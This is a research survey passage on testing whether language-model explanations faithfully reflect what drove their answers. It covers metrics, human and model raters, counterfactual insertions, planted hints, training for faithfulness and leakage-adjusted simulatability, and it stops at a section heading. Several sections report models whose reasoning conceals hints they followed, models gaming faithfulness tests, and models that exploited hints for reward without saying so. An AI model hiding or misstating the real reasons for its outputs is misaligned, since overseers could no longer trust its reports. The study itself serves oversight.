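Two studies from 2021 measured how closely automatic scores agree with human judgement. Kayser and colleagues used 3,566 explanations that four models generated for questions about images. *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) used explanations that people wrote for three diagrams of causes and effects, such as a burglary setting off an alarm. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings. A correlation of 1 means that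 a score puts the explanations in the same order as people do, and 0 means that there is no relationship.

| Score | Clinciu and colleagues (informativeness) | Kayser and colleagues (all data) | VQA-X only | VCR only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.31 | 0.222 | 0.396 | 0.032 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.13 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.038 |
| METEOR | 0.09 | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.113 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.138 |
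| BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.128 |

BLEU-1 and METEOR match words, while BLEU-4 also matches sequences of up to four words. BERTScore and BLEURT use a language model to compare meanings, which helps a little, but even the best correlations across each full dataset are low. The scores are nearly useless on VCR, a set of questions about film scenes. Kayser and colleagues suggest this is because VCR explanations are more speculative, so the same answer can be explained in more ways.

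Word-overlap metrics can rank explanations in the opposite order from human raters, as two examples from Clinciu and colleagues show. Raters gave "Subsidy and harvest independently affect cost. Cost affects buys." a median of 6 out of 7 for informativeness, but its BLEU-1 score was 0.06. They gave "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" a 2, but its BLEU-1 score was 0.28.

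These scores may also measure language quality better than reasoning. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), BLEU and BERTScore matched human judgments of grammar well, but clearly differed from human judgments of whether an explanation was sufficient and concise.

Researchers still compare explanations with a human reference. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, measure plausibility partly with BARTScore, a newer score that uses a language model to make this comparison. A better measure of meaning would give credit for a paraphrase, but it would still mark down an explanation that cited a goal if the reference cited only a smile, even though the two reasons are equally good.

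### What human raters are asked

People can rate explanations directly, without comparing them to a reference. The survey *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) recommends that all work on free-text explanations include some human evaluation, even if only on a small sample.

The questions for raters vary a good deal. Kayser and colleagues had raters answer the original question themselves, to make sure they had thought about it, and then asked whether the explanation justified the answer, with the options "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" and "no". Kunz and colleagues asked five yes-or-no questions, about whether the explanation was well formed, supported the label, was factually correct, gave a valid line of reasoning and added new information. Sun had 12 people rank three explanations of each claim by helpfulness, coverage, lack of repetition, consistency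 and overall quality.

None of these questions is about how the model reached its answer. Raters couldn't judge that, because they see only the input, the answer and the explanation.

Raters often disagree even on the questions they can answer. Kunz and colleagues rated explanations from e-SNLI and ECQA, a more detailed set of explanations for CommonsenseQA. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows more than two raters. For human-written explanations, agreement on whether the reasoning was valid was only 0.18 on ECQA and −0.06 on e-SNLI. The raters were three of the researchers, so unfamiliarity with the task isn't a likely cause. On average, they accepted the reasoning in 49% of the human explanations in ECQA, which makes those explanations a doubtful standard for judging a model.

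Explanations that people rated higher were also no more useful to another model. Kunz and colleagues compared explanations from two versions of GPT-2, one trained only to explain and the other trained to answer as well. On ECQA, raters found valid reasoning in 28.5% of the first model's explanations and 10.7% of the second's. Yet a classifier given the question and an explanation was right 46.0% of the time with the first model's explanations and 46.8% with the second's. They suggest that even false statements may have given the classifier helpful context. GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

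A rater's expertise also affects how they judge an explanation. The opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical diagnosis, where technical vocabulary may convince a layperson while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed or the facts invented. The paper argues that researchers should collect and report expert and lay judgements separately. It also argues that evaluations should accept several valid explanations for subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech, where people with different backgrounds may disagree about both the label and the reason.

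### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, especially from experts. Namazov and colleagues put the cost of their small legal study at thousands of euros. Many researchers therefore use language models as raters, but two recent studies found the models to be poor substitutes.

Wang and colleagues studied whether quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely, makes the model's explanations worse. In their user study, 48 native English speakers rated explanations of e-SNLI answers for trustworthiness and coherence on a five-point scale. No subject expertise was required. The participants agreed fairly well in their ratings of free-text explanations, with an alpha of 0.71, and generally preferred explanations from the full-precision models.

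Language models then rated the same items. Their ratings mostly agreed with each other, especially on coherence, but their agreement with people's ratings was weak or even negative and never statistically significant. Wang and colleagues suggest that the differences in quality were subtle, and that the models may have relied on surface features such as fluency and length. If so, agreement among model judges is weak evidence that their ratings are accurate, because they may share the same bias.

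Namazov and colleagues had three open models repeat the legal expert's task. The highest agreement with the expert was a kappa of 0.40, which Llama 3.1 70B reached when judging whether the highlights were sufficient. With only 30 sets of highlights, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71. Giving the models examples of the expert's decisions helped one of them on this question and made the other two slightly worse.

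All three models in the legal study date from 2023 or 2024, and stronger judges might agree with people much more closely. But even a judge that imitated people perfectly would measure only plausibility.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

A good argument for a wrong answer can make people more willing to accept it. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested this with 100 multiple-choice questions, half from CommonsenseQA and half from Social IQA, a dataset about social situations. For each question, they had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against each of two answers, the correct one and a wrong one. After reading one or both arguments about an answer, people rated how plausible it was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

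One question is where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is "bedroom". GPT-4o generated an argument for this answer, that a bedroom is private, and an argument against it, that a bedroom is communal in many households.

The table shows how the average ratings changed, compared with ratings from an earlier study in which people saw no argument.

| Answer | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
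|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, Social IQA | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| Wrong, CommonsenseQA | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 |
| Correct, Social IQA | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| Correct, CommonsenseQA | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 |

Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point but, surprisingly, lowered the ratings of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers may infer that it is only plausible. Together, these changes cut the average lead of correct answers over wrong ones by over 40%, from about 1.8 points to 1.0 on Social IQA and from about 1.9 to 1.1 on CommonsenseQA.

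Some of this could be because extreme ratings drift towards the middle when different people repeat the task. That can't explain all of it, because arguments against the wrong answers made their already low ratings even lower.

Supporting arguments swayed language models more than people. When Palta and colleagues gave the same task to 17 models, these arguments raised the models' average ratings of wrong answers by 0.82 to 1.03 points, about twice the human effect. This is another reason for caution about using models as judges, since an explanation that misleads a person may mislead a model judge even more.

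Palta and colleagues assigned the answers that GPT-4o argued for, so its arguments were not self-explanations. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that self-explanations often seem persuasive to people even when the model's answer is wrong, which may make errors harder to notice. Ajwani and colleagues (2025) call it "adversarial helpfulness" when an explanation makes a wrong answer look right.

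Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating self-explanations as arguments for people to weigh, whether or not they accurately describe a model's reasoning. This use is sensible, but the results of Palta and colleagues suggest it is difficult in practice. When people read arguments on both sides, the gap between their ratings of correct and wrong answers was about 1.0 point on Social IQA and 1.5 points on CommonsenseQA. They distinguished the answers better when they read no arguments.

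### Why agreement cannot establish faithfulness

Suppose two models answer "neutral" for the e-SNLI pair about the child in the swing, one by comparing the sentences and the other by relying on a single telltale word. Both give the explanation "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." Both models will get the same score from any rater or any comparison with a human explanation, because the input, answer and explanation are identical and neither method examines how the model reached its answer. The same holds if both models highlight "mother" and "daughter" instead of writing an explanation.

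Low agreement with human rationales doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. If a model relies on features that people wouldn't use, a faithful explanation should differ from a human one. Carton and colleagues also found that human highlights often do poorly on deletion tests, so they aren't a reliable guide to what a model uses.

This limit applies equally to both forms, but it is easier to forget with free text. A highlight can contain only words from the input, so it may reveal a bad basis for a decision. The legal expert could tell at once that "000.8. on 28" was no reason to find a violation. A language model asked to explain the same prediction in its own words would probably write complete sentences about the facts of the case, whatever the classifier had relied on. GPT-4o could argue with equal fluency that a bedroom is private and that it isn't.

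Training may add to the problem. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that developers optimise language models to give coherent and helpful replies, and that these replies tend to match the user's views. Readers easily accept an explanation that fits what they already believe.

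## Changing the input and checking whether the explanation mentions the change

Two models that give the same answer and the same explanation may still respond differently when the input changes. In the example of the child in the swing, replacing the telltale word may change the answer of the model that relied on it, while the model that compared the two sentences will probably answer as before. Testers can use such changes to find out what an answer depends on, then check whether the explanation mentions it. They need neither access to the model's internals nor a human explanation for comparison.

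### The counterfactual test

Atanasova and colleagues, who also devised the input reconstruction test, introduced the counterfactual test in the same paper. It has three steps:

1. Insert a word or a short phrase into the input.
2. Run the model again, and keep the case only if the answer changes.
3. Look for the inserted text in the explanation of the new answer. If it isn't there, count the explanation as unfaithful.

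In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained, "Not all men are tall." When "blue" was inserted before "suit" in the hypothesis, the model switched to "contradiction", which makes sense because the man's suit is black. But its new explanation, "A man is not a tall person," does not mention "blue".

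Atanasova and colleagues searched for such words in two ways. They trained a T5-Base model to insert text that would fit a different answer, and they inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. Each method tried four candidates at each of four positions. The table combines the results of both methods and shows, for each dataset, the model setup with the highest total.

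| Dataset | Items where an insertion changed the answer | Share of these with the inserted text missing from the explanation | Detected failures, as a share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 67.31% | 55.03% | 37.04% |
| ComVE | 61.80% | 83.98% | 51.90% |
| CoS-E | 67.45% | 87.54% | 59.04% |

Atanasova and colleagues warn that the last column does not estimate how many explanations are unfaithful overall. The test covers only answers that an insertion has changed, and a tester who tries more words at more positions could find more failures in the same model.

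### Objections to looking for the word

An inserted word may change the answer indirectly, by making the model rely on a different part of the input. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this but expect it to be rare. They also argue that the explanation should mention the word anyway, since inserting it changed the answer.

An example in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard such cases are to judge. The premise has an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building, and the hypothesis is that the older man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When "greyish" was inserted before "building", it gave "entailment" 93.8%, and explained that the man is sweeping the ground, "which implies he is outdoors". Perhaps "greyish" made the model treat the scene as viewed from outside, in which case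 the explanation is partly right, but a reader would not guess from it that the answer depended on the building's colour.

String matching also misses synonyms, and it wrongly counts "the colour blue is irrelevant here" as a mention of "blue". Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 cases by hand and found no paraphrases, but their T5-Base models had learned to imitate short human explanations, and current models vary their wording much more. Siegel and colleagues tried using a language model to judge mentions instead, but early results suggested that it would also make errors.

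Redundant evidence is a problem for this test, as it is for deletion tests. If the input already contains a good enough reason for the answer, inserting a second one barely changes the probabilities, so the new reason appears unimportant.

The most damaging objection is that a model can get a perfect score by copying the input. An explanation that repeats the whole input always contains the inserted word, so the test never counts it as unfaithful, even though it doesn't show which words mattered.

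### Correlating influence with mentions

In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel and colleagues proposed a correlational version of the test to deal with copying. It checks whether explanations mention influential words more often than words that made little difference. It also measures influence on a continuous scale, whereas the original test can count a word as influential if it moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51%, but not if it moves it from 1% to 49%.

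The measure of influence is the total variation distance. If *P* and *Q* are the model's probabilities for each answer before and after the insertion, then:

distance = ½ × the sum over all answers of |*P*(answer) − *Q*(answer)|

The total variation distance between the predictions before and after the change to the input ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete change). In the "greyish" example, the probability of "entailment" rose from 0.2% to 93.8%, "neutral" fell from 99.8% to 6.1%, and "contradiction" stayed at zero. The distance is half the sum of these changes, (93.6 + 93.7) / 2 = 93.65 percentage points, or about 0.94.

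A model's score is the correlation between this distance and a mention variable, which is 1 if the explanation contains the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a tester inserts four words, one at a time, and the two most influential ones change the answer. The table compares three models using invented numbers.

| Influence of the inserted word | Model A mentions it | Model B mentions it | Model C (copies the input) |
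|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 | No | No | Yes |
| **Unfaithful, original test** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Correlation** | 0.97 | 0.56 | None |

The original test cannot distinguish between the three models, but the correlation differs. It is lower for model B because that model mentions a word that hardly mattered, and there is no correlation for model C because it mentions everything.

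Real results can change just as much. Siegel and colleagues tested Llama 2 models, giving them 20 examples with human explanations in the prompt. These are the results for the largest model, Llama 2 70B, when it answered first and explained afterwards:

| Dataset | Unfaithful, original test (lower is better) | Correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
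| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA has the best score on the original test and the worst on the correlational one. Its explanations are wordy and repeat much of the question, so they usually contain the inserted word whether or not it had any influence. The model picked up this style from the human-written examples in its prompt, so it might score quite differently with other examples.

Having the model explain before answering did not consistently help. It raised the correlation on ComVE to 0.238 but lowered it on e-SNLI to 0.304.

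### Model size and instruction tuning

The 2025 study by Siegel and colleagues covers 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. It also simplifies the correlational test by recording only whether the answer changed, so the test can be used on commercial models that don't report probabilities. Across all settings, the simplified score accounted for 92% of the variance in the correlational score, while the original test's score accounted for only 9%. The important improvement was therefore counting unnecessary mentions, and using probabilities mattered much less than the 2024 paper's title suggests.

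Both correlational scores have a weakness of their own, which is that they depend on how often insertions change the answer. Let *h* be the share of influential words that the explanations mention, *f* the share of uninfluential words that they mention, and *k* the number of influential words divided by the number of uninfluential ones. The simplified score is then:

√*k* × (*h* − *f*) / √[(*hk* + *f*) × ((1 − *h*)*k* + 1 − *f*)]

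A model that mentions 80% of influential words and 20% of the others scores 0.60 if the two kinds of word are equally common (*k* = 1). If only about one insertion in a hundred changes the answer (*k* = 0.01), the same model scores 0.15, although its explanations are just as informative. Such imbalance is normal. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen2.5-72B. When influential words are this rare, unnecessary mentions of other words largely determine the score, so the metric favours short explanations.

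Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a third measure, F-AUROC. They ask for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot *h* against *f* for each. The area under the curve is 0.5 if mentions carry no information about influence and 1 if they perfectly separate influential words from the rest. Unlike correlation, this area doesn't depend on how rare the influential words are.

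Within each model family, larger models did better on F-AUROC, and scores on all the measures rose with accuracy on the task. Models with instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, did better than untuned ones on ECQA and worse on e-SNLI. Much of the difference came from how much the models wrote. Tuning made it possible to ask for a longer or shorter explanation, but it did not clearly improve the trade-off between mentioning what mattered and leaving out what didn't.

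The size trend may also be weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. The tasks involve everyday common sense, so a capable model probably relies on the same facts that a person would cite. A model that has merely learned to write convincing explanations will then mention the right facts without any insight into its own decisions. Siegel and colleagues raise this possibility and note that oversight matters most when people would not approve of a model's real reasons.

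### Changing concepts instead of words

Explanations usually refer to concepts such as someone's age or experience, and seldom to a single adverb, so Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) change whole concepts in *Walk the Talk?*. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. With only the genders swapped, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned skills, personality and age, but never gender.

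For each question, GPT-4o lists the concepts and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The model under test answers every version 50 times. A concept's measured effect is how far the distribution of answers shifts, and its stated effect is how often the explanations imply it mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two. Because each question contains only a few concepts, Matton and colleagues pool information across questions with a statistical model that assumes similar concepts have effects of similar size.

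They used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets give 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 [0.42, 1.00] | 0.50 [0.18, 0.77] |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 [0.24, 0.86] | 0.34 [0.05, 0.65] |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 [0.28, 0.91] | 0.30 [0.01, 0.59] |

The oldest and weakest model did best on both sets, the opposite of the trend in the study of 75 models. However, the intervals overlap so much that the ranking could easily be due to chance.

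The individual cases are more useful than the scores because they show what an explanation leaves out. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and GPT-4o had to choose who is generally incompetent. It almost always chose "undetermined" and cited the ambiguity of the evidence. When the question no longer mentioned wealth, the model often chose the man asking for help. The mention of wealth was therefore part of why it had chosen "undetermined", but its explanations never included this. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training taught the model to avoid such judgements.

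GPT-3.5 had a higher overall score, but its explanations more often concealed social bias, which Matton and colleagues consider potentially more harmful. Explanations also omitted influences unrelated to bias. In a medical case about a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers more than any other concept. The explanations never mentioned it, though they always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect.

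Rewriting a question realistically is difficult, and GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes. Some concepts are also so closely linked that changing one alone doesn't show its effect. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add that changing one concept at a time misses how concepts interact. When they applied the method to breast cancer patients' records, it produced medically inconsistent cases.

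### Planted hints

Testers can also plant a hint that points to a particular answer and check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this approach in 2023. They showed that cues such as a supposed expert's suggested answer could sway models without being mentioned in their chains of thought. Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. When one of six kinds of hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

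Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relation to model size.

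The rates depend heavily on the method used to decide whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint. Young used two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for phrases such as "the professor said", and a panel of three models judged the chains where it found none.

| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
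|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For the professor's opinion, the gap is over 40 percentage points. A model can easily mention the professor but give another reason for its answer, which passes the phrase search but not the stricter judge.

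This also makes it hard to compare studies over time. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of influential hints in Young's experiment, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. But Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may also have changed. The increase is therefore not good evidence that the model's reasoning had become more faithful.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint can depend even more on the kind of hint than on the model. Young cites Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

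A reader who sees only the final answer is much less likely to see the hint mentioned. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. GPT-OSS-120B referred to the hint in 93.0% of its chains and in none of its answers. Young describes this as suppression, although an answer may leave out the hint simply because it is short. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young found that in 11.8% of the cases in which a model followed a hint, neither the chain of thought nor the answer acknowledged it.

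Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They tested this by drawing many responses to the same question. If the hint was left out by chance or for lack of space, some of the other chains should mention it. With 16 chains per question, the probability that at least one mentioned a professor's hint was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B, but below 0.5 for two Llama models. Extra chains made little difference when the hint was in metadata or was a visual mark beside the answer.

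A figure of 0.9 is possible even when most explanations omit the hint. If every chain had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it would be about 0.9, but someone who read only one explanation would still miss it most of the time. The contrast between kinds of hint is more informative, because it suggests that these models hardly ever mention some influences, however many chains they produce.

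### Teaching models to mention what influenced them

When an explanation leaves out influential words, a simple remedy is to point them out to the model. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, did this without training the model. The model answers and explains its answer, then receives a critique and rewrites the explanation, for up to three rounds. The critique is either free text written by the same model or a list of the five most important input words, obtained from an attribution method or by asking the model.

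On the original counterfactual test, an average of 54.81% of explanations were unfaithful across four models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and three datasets (ComVE, ECQA and e-SNLI). That share fell to 36.02% with a word list based on attention weights, 37.23% when the model chose the words itself, and 47.58% with free-text criticism.

The original test doesn't penalize unnecessary mentions, and the explanations grew longer with each round. Length alone can't explain the gain, since free-text criticism produced the longest explanations and the smallest improvement. But a list of the most important words will often include the inserted word that changed the answer, so this method supplies much of what the test checks for. A correlational score would have shown whether the explanations had also become more selective.

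Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They inserted either random words or hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" into the input. They rewarded an explanation if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not. The insertion had changed the answer in half of the training cases, so a model that always or never mentioned it would be rewarded only half the time.

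With random words, the simplified correlational score rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B. With hints, the reported scores were 0.664 and 0.607, but the paper gives the same two figures for a separate experiment on detecting influence, so one pair may be a misprint.

In that other experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained the models to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became much better at this, but their explanations still did not mention the influence. Detecting an influence and disclosing it when asked for a reason are apparently separate skills, at least in models of this size.

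The rewarded behaviour carried over to datasets not used in training, with scores of up to 0.691, but much less well to other kinds of insertion. Llama trained on random words scored 0.178 on hints. This effect is weak but interesting, because a rule about adverbs should not help with a hint such as a teacher's opinion. Qwen showed no such transfer, and training on hints did not help either model with random words.

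### Passing without becoming more faithful

Siegel and colleagues' 2025 paper defines gaming a test precisely, in terms of the score a model can reach when its mentions are statistically independent of what influenced it. Such a model can get a perfect score on the original counterfactual test by copying the input into its explanation. It can get no more than 0 on either correlational score, and no more than 0.5, the minimum, on F-AUROC. A model therefore needs some information about which words matter to do well on these newer measures.

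A model could provide that information without insight into its own decision, by learning which kinds of words tend to change answers in general and mentioning those. Siegel and colleagues list other possibilities, such as explanations that mention only adjectives and adverbs, since those are the words testers insert, or that string together relevant words with no argument connecting them. The tests check only whether the right word appears, so an explanation that named it but gave a nonsensical account of its role would pass.

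Cheah and colleagues looked for two such shortcuts. The trained models did not copy more of the input when they correctly mentioned an insertion. They did write shorter explanations, especially when they left the insertion out, which lowers the risk of an unwanted mention but also gives the reader less information. Cheah and colleagues labelled the influential insertions only once, before training, even though training can change a model's answers. They warn that some of the gain may come from decisions shifting towards these old labels instead of from better disclosure.

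It would be more worrying if a model reported its reasons accurately except when people would object to them. Siegel and colleagues think this is a particular risk if developers reward models for both faithfulness scores and human approval. Zaman and Srivastava warn against training models to mention hints, because a model could learn to do so without otherwise describing its decisions any better. There is already some evidence that ordinary training can make a model's stated reasons diverge from its behaviour. By Young's account, Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, their chains of thought mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

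*Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, proposes starting from the explanation instead. The tester writes new prompts that vary the factors a chain of thought presents as decisive, and rewards the model if its behaviour matches the explanation. It would be harder for a model to pass this test by naming the right words, because its stated reasons have to hold in new cases. But a model could also pass by changing its behaviour to fit a convenient explanation. Critics such as Parcalabescu and Frank argue that many tests of this kind measure self-consistency, not faithfulness.

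### When models stop falling for cues

A hint test can use only cases where the hint changes the model's answer. If a model switches its answer on 5 of 500 questions, its acknowledgement rate is based on only those five unusual cases, and if it never switches, the rate can't be calculated. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem. They argue that tests based on planted cues or reasoning errors will inevitably stop working as models improve, and they quote the model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

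The open-weight models that Young tested in early 2026 still switched to the hinted answer between 20.2% and 44.6% of the time, averaged over the six hints. More accurate models were not always harder to sway. Qwen3.5-27B, which got 84.6% of the questions right without hints, was the most easily influenced, while the least accurate model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, switched only 26.3% of the time. However, Young's hints were blunt, and the most capable models of late 2026 may well ignore them.

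Testers can respond by looking for influences that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses counterfactual experiments to find them in ordinary model behaviour, and reports many varied cases of unfaithful chains of thought. It also describes cases that researchers don't traditionally classify as unfaithful, because the reasoning leaves out an important part of the decision but gives no false cause. In one of these, a model's background knowledge overrode a user's explicit request, and the reasoning gave no sign of it. The paper also cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found frontier models answering "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X. But such contradictions are reasoning errors, so they too should become rarer.

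A more lasting solution is to change facts that should affect the answer. Even a model that ignores a professor's opinion must respond to a patient's symptoms, so such changes will always alter some answers. Mayne and colleagues compare real records that differ in one or two details and measure how much an explanation of the model's answer to the first record helps an observer predict its answer to the second.

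Irrelevant changes to the input separate faithful explanations from merely plausible ones more sharply than relevant changes do. If a new symptom changes a diagnosis, any sensible explanation will mention the symptom, even one from a model with no insight into its own decision. But an explanation is likely to mention that the word "greyish" changed an answer only if it reflects what actually happened. However, better models learn to ignore irrelevant cues.

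## Testing whether an explanation helps predict the model

An accurate explanation of how a model decides should help someone predict what the model will do. Simulatability is a measure of how much it helps. An observer, either a person or another model, predicts the model's output once without the explanation and once with it:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

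If an observer correctly predicts 60 of a model's 100 answers from the inputs alone and 75 after reading the explanations, the gain is 15 percentage points. The test works for both highlights and free text because the observer reads the explanation and the model's input stays intact.

Sun applied this test to highlights by adding the most important words or phrases to the input of an "agent" model that stands in for a person. Sun argues that highlights contain no information beyond the input, so unlike free text, they don't risk giving away the answer. But highlights may carry that risk too, since Jacovi and Goldberg predicted models' decisions better than chance from the pattern of highlighted words alone.

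*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares rationales that models write themselves with attribution scores put into words. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), chains of thought gave observers much stronger signals than the attributions did.

### The model's answer or the correct answer

The observer has to predict the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers "tasty" to the question about eating a hamburger with friends and explains that hamburgers taste good. This explanation helps an observer predict "tasty", so it raises the simulatability score. If the observer were scored on predicting the correct answer, "have fun", the same explanation would lower the score, although it may describe the model's reasoning accurately.

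Wiegreffe and colleagues had their reader models predict the correct answer rather than the output of the model being explained, so the gains and losses reported earlier for their explanations are not strictly simulatability scores. They did this because some of their experiments added so much noise to the inputs that the model's outputs became too degenerate to simulate.

An observer who knows the subject may also give their own answer to the question instead of predicting the model's. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses a language model as the observer and warns it against this in the prompt.

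### When the explanation gives away the answer

An explanation can raise the observer's accuracy just by giving away the answer, as "People eat hamburgers with friends to have fun" does. To correct for this label leakage, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score known as LAS:

1. The observer predicts the model's answer from the explanation alone, without the input. If the prediction is right, the item counts as leaking.
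2. The tester calculates the simulatability gain separately for leaking and non-leaking items.
3. The LAS score is the plain average of the two gains, however many items each group contains.

An invented example shows why this matters. Two systems each explain 100 answers, and the observer gets 60 right without any explanation.

| System and group | Items | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Gain (points) |
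|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, leaking | 80 | 48 | 80 | +40 |
| A, non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 6 | −30 |
| **A, all** | 100 | 60 | 86 | **+26** |
| B, leaking | 20 | 12 | 20 | +40 |
| B, non-leaking | 80 | 48 | 60 | +15 |
| **B, all** | 100 | 60 | 80 | **+20** |

System A has the higher raw gain only because most of its explanations give away the answer. The rest mislead the observer. Its LAS score is (40 − 30) / 2 = 5, while system B's is (40 + 15) / 2 = 27.5.

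Hase and colleagues used T5-Base as the observer. They trained it on the outputs of the model it had to predict, hiding either the input or the explanation at random so that it learned to use both. Using this observer, they estimated that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and about 97% of those in e-SNLI leak the answer. They don't consider leakage a fault in itself. "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" probably gives away the label "contradiction", but it also gives a real reason for that label.

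They compared human explanations with explanations from four model designs, all built on T5-Base. Accuracy in the table is the percentage of answers the observer predicted correctly when given both the input and the explanation.

| Source of explanations | e-SNLI accuracy | e-SNLI LAS | CoS-E accuracy | CoS-E LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.36 | 4.31 | 90.11 | 14.73 |
| Explain every option, then choose | 99.84 | 6.74 | 88.53 | 10.32 |
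| Explain, then predict | 93.87 | 0.55 | 82.21 | 3.76 |
| One model, explanation based on its answer | 99.97 | 4.34 | 92.31 | −1.31 |
| One model, explanation not based on its answer | 93.72 | −15.83 | 81.05 | −7.07 |

On CoS-E, the observer was most accurate with the fourth system's explanations, but those explanations had an LAS score of about zero. The second system came close to the human scores on both datasets. LAS did not correlate with BLEU, the word-overlap score.

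Giving both groups equal weight makes the score unstable when one group is tiny. If 97% of explanations leak, half of the score depends on the other 3%, and if all of them leak, the score can't be computed. The second system's e-SNLI score is 6.74 ± 4.53 (95% confidence interval), so its lead over the human explanations is unreliable.

Three of the researchers acted as the observer for 600 items. Their judgments of leakage correlated fairly well with T5's (0.53), but their item-level gains correlated only moderately (0.29). They could guess the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 classified as non-leaking. People were better at predicting human labels, while T5 was better at predicting model outputs. The average difference was 12.83 percentage points, so the choice of observer matters a good deal.

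Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations did not track LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer, which is another reason not to treat ratings as evidence of faithfulness.

### Measuring only the new information

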